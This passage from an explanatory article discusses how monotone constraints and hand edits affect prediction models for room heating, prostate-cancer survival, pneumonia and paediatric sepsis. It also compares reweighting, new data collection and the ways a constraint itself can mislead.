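This is positive whatever f has learned, as long as a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1. The 2021 network met these conditions without being constrained to. The later version for three rooms learns the logarithm of each coefficient, which keeps the coefficients positive.

The guarantee did not reduce accuracy. For one bedroom, the constrained network's average error three days ahead was 0.88 °C, compared with 1.48 °C for a conventional heat-flow model. Over three random seeds, an ordinary LSTM fitted the training data much better than the constrained network (a scaled error of 0.76 against 1.91) but did worse on held-out data (2.17 against 1.78). The constraint therefore seems to have reduced overfitting. With three rooms, the constrained networks were more accurate than the LSTM by at most 0.10 °C, too little to show much of an advantage.

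In the three-room study, Di Natale and colleagues also trained two networks to correct the same heat-flow equations. The network that received the heating power and temperatures as inputs often reversed the effect of heating and had an error of 1.79 °C. The network without those inputs got the direction of that effect right and had a lower error of 1.50 °C.

The size of the response is less certain. In the 2021 study, Di Natale and colleagues set the starting value of the coefficient *a* using a rule of thumb that full heating warms the room by 1 °C in two hours. The coefficients changed only slowly during training, and their final values could depend on the random seed. The predicted effect of heating may therefore depend as much on the rule of thumb as on the records. The guarantee also doesn't cover sunlight, which *f* handles, so the network could still learn that more sun cools the room.

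### Nine constraints on a cancer model

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 85,432 American men to test monotone constraints. The men were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiation. An XGBoost model predicted from 23 inputs whether each patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of them were.

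To decide what to constrain, the researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each input would affect survival if the others stayed the same. They took the inputs on which a majority agreed and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine inputs that should never raise predicted survival as they increase: age, other illnesses, the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look, and four measures of the cancer's stage.

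The researchers trained the model with and without these constraints on 68,345 patients and tested it on the other 17,087. The AUC was 0.77 both times. Predicted survival never rose as the tumour stage, the PSA level or the second cell grade increased in the constrained model, but it moved up and down in the unconstrained one.

They also trained both versions on smaller samples, from 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy only in samples of 100 or 200 patients. In larger samples, the two versions scored about the same. D'Amour and colleagues would expect this if many models are equally accurate and some of them already have the right response. The two versions' predictions became more alike as the samples grew, but the difference stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

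### Violations where patients are plentiful

The unconstrained model broke the clinicians' rules at values with many patients as well as at values with few, so a shortage of patients at a particular value cannot explain all the violations. A developer who checked only the sparse ends of each curve would have missed some of them.

However, the evidence is limited to partial dependence plots of three inputs from one trained model. Because the overall stage group partly summarises the tumour stage, many of the input combinations behind these plots must be rare or impossible. Sparse data for those combinations may therefore explain some of these violations, even at values that are common by themselves.

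Vallon and colleagues suggest underspecification and noise or bias in the data as causes. Their patient selection may also be a cause. They excluded men last known to be alive less than ten years after treatment but kept men who had died in that time, so selection depended on the outcome. This would only add a constant to the log odds if survivors at every stage were equally likely to drop out of contact, but it would change the shape of the curve if dropping out was more common at some stages, even with thousands of patients at each stage. The researchers acknowledge that their filters may have caused some bias, but do not expect it to affect their main results much.

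### Could clinicians tell the models apart?

Six clinicians then compared the constrained and unconstrained models on 216 patients, 36 each. For each patient, the clinician saw one bar chart per model, showing the Shapley attributions of its five most important inputs, and chose the better prediction. The clinicians did not know how the models differed.

Clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They chose it more often when the two sets of attributions differed more. The odds rose by about 34% for each extra unit of difference, on a scale where the average was about 5 (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians' preferences could help train such models.

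That seems optimistic. If the clinicians favoured the constrained model when the difference was large but not overall, they must have leaned towards the unconstrained one when the difference was small. Only one clinician saw each patient, and the analysis adjusts for differences between pairs of models but not between clinicians. The models in this experiment were also trained on data from only 400 patients, so the result may not apply to the full model.

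The charts may partly explain this. A monotone constraint limits how a prediction can change when an input changes, but a bar chart shows each input's contribution at one patient's current values. A clinician could find both charts plausible even if one model would predict better survival for the same patient with a more advanced tumour.

### Editing the curves by hand

A person can redraw one curve in an additive model without changing the others. Wang and colleagues built a tool for this, GAM Changer, which lets the user select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, remove its effect, or make it rise throughout with the smallest possible change.

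They used it with a physician to repair the pneumonia model. They gave patients over 100 the same score for age as slightly younger patients, which reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004. Among the 28 patients affected, the edited model wrongly predicted death for two more survivors. They also smoothed the jump in risk between ages 86 and 87 and set the effect of asthma to zero.

A penalty would also have stopped at zero, which is probably still too low for a patient who is sent home. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative and say that more experiments are needed. The edit is at least safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining, which could let related inputs such as chronic lung disease take over part of the effect.

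A physician on the team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, using data on 26,564 patients. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104 °F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine lowers the fever, and the physician flattened the dip. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure, where most readings are probably errors, but left a suspicious jump in risk at very high blood pressure because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. These edits depend on medical knowledge and on a judgement about which mistakes matter more, so another hospital could reasonably make different edits.

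### Reweighting the cases

Suppose that p_train(x) is the share of training cases with inputs x and p_use(x) is their share among the cases the model will face. Reweighting multiplies each training case's error by

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x).

A combination that is five times as common in use as in training then counts five times. Averaged over the training data, the weighted error is

Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · (average error at x) = Σ p_use(x) · (average error at x),

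so the model trains as if its inputs had the right distribution. But the average error at each x still comes from the recorded outcomes. If selection depended only on the inputs, those outcomes are representative and the correction works. If it depended on the outcome, they remain distorted.

In the X + Y example, reweighting makes the result worse. The filter keeps few cases with low x, so their weights are high: 5.2 at x = −1, compared with 0.55 at x = 1. These are also the cases that the filter distorts most. The table compares the mean squared errors of several lines on the whole population:

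| Line | Slope | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the filtered data | −0.21 | 1.92 |
| Same, with the slope not allowed below zero | 0 | 1.55 |
| Same, reweighted instead of constrained | −0.45 | 2.51 |
| True relationship | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The constraint removes about 40% of the excess error. On held-out cases that passed the filter, it raises the error slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63.

Reweighting also fails where p_train(x) is zero, because there are no cases to weight. The pneumonia records, for example, contain no patients with heart rates between 40 and 120. Where cases are rare, the result depends heavily on a few of them. If a region has 1% of the training cases but 20% of the cases in use, each of its training cases gets a weight of 20. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 10,000 weighted cases then provide about as much information as 2,150 unweighted ones.

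Reweighting helps most when a model is too rigid to fit every region at once. A flexible model can already fit each region separately, so it gains less. Kuang and colleagues instead chose weights to reduce the correlations between inputs. This makes a model less able to use a noise input in place of a curve it cannot represent.

### Collecting the missing cases

New cases can provide information that weights cannot. In the invented room where the heater always follows the weather, the formulas T = O + 2H and T = 16 + 0.2 × O both fit every record. Measuring the room's temperature with the heater off when it is 0 °C outside would distinguish them, because the first predicts 0 °C and the second predicts 16 °C.

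Choosing the inputs deliberately also makes each case more informative. By the earlier formula, the chance of a reversed sign depends on the spread of the input multiplied by the square root of the number of cases. If setting the heater to its extremes doubles the spread, a quarter as many cases keep that chance the same. Choosing cases by their inputs does not distort the relationship, provided the new settings do not depend on anything else that affects the outcome.

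The missing data can be hard to collect. Di Natale and colleagues point out that most buildings are occupied by people who want a comfortable temperature, so even several years of records contain almost no heating in summer. Some experiments would also be unethical, such as sending patients with asthma home at random. In such cases, constraining the model may be the only option.

### When the constraint is the mistake

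**The expert may be wrong.** Vallon and colleagues also trained the model with all nine constraints reversed, to see whether arbitrary constraints would do as little harm as the clinicians' ones. Accuracy fell at every sample size. This suggests that a drop in accuracy would reveal gross mistakes, but the test reversed nine constraints at once, including the one on age, so it does not show that anyone would notice a single wrong one. A drop in accuracy also does not prove that the expert is wrong. In the X + Y example, the correct constraint lowers accuracy on held-out cases because those cases share the training data's bias. If accuracy falls, the developer has to work out whether the knowledge or the data is at fault.

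**The true relationship may change direction.** Both high and low body temperature can be signs of sepsis, so forcing the risk to rise with temperature would be dangerous. The usual fix is to constrain only part of the range, as GAM Changer allows, but people may disagree about which part. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model in which the chance of repaying a loan first rose with the borrower's existing debt and later fell. Five of them thought the initial rise made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five flattened it anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. Another participant worried that such a tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they liked.

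**Constraining the sign of an effect does not fix its size.** The heat-flow equations for the apartment gave a response to heating with the right sign but almost no magnitude, and the mass-conserving river networks failed other probes. A developer who knows roughly how large the effect should be can require a minimum slope as well as a sign, or estimate the size from a few accurate measurements, as in the one-point correction of the interatomic potentials. If nobody knows the size, the constraint will prevent the wrong sign, but the model may still be useless for control.

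**A constraint can hide a confounder.** If the developers of the pneumonia model had required from the start that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the curve for asthma would have been flat, and they might not have asked why. The reversed sign led Caruana and colleagues to suspect that early treatment had also distorted the curves for chest pain and chronic lung disease. A constraint on asthma would not have corrected those curves.

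This last objection is mainly about the order of work. A developer can first train the model without constraints, list the places where it breaks a known rule and look for the cause of each. Vallon and colleagues trained the model with and without constraints, so they could see where the constraints changed it, but they did not trace each violation to its cause. If the cause is an unrecorded treatment, adding that treatment to the data is better than adding a constraint, because the model can then learn the size of the effect as well as its sign.
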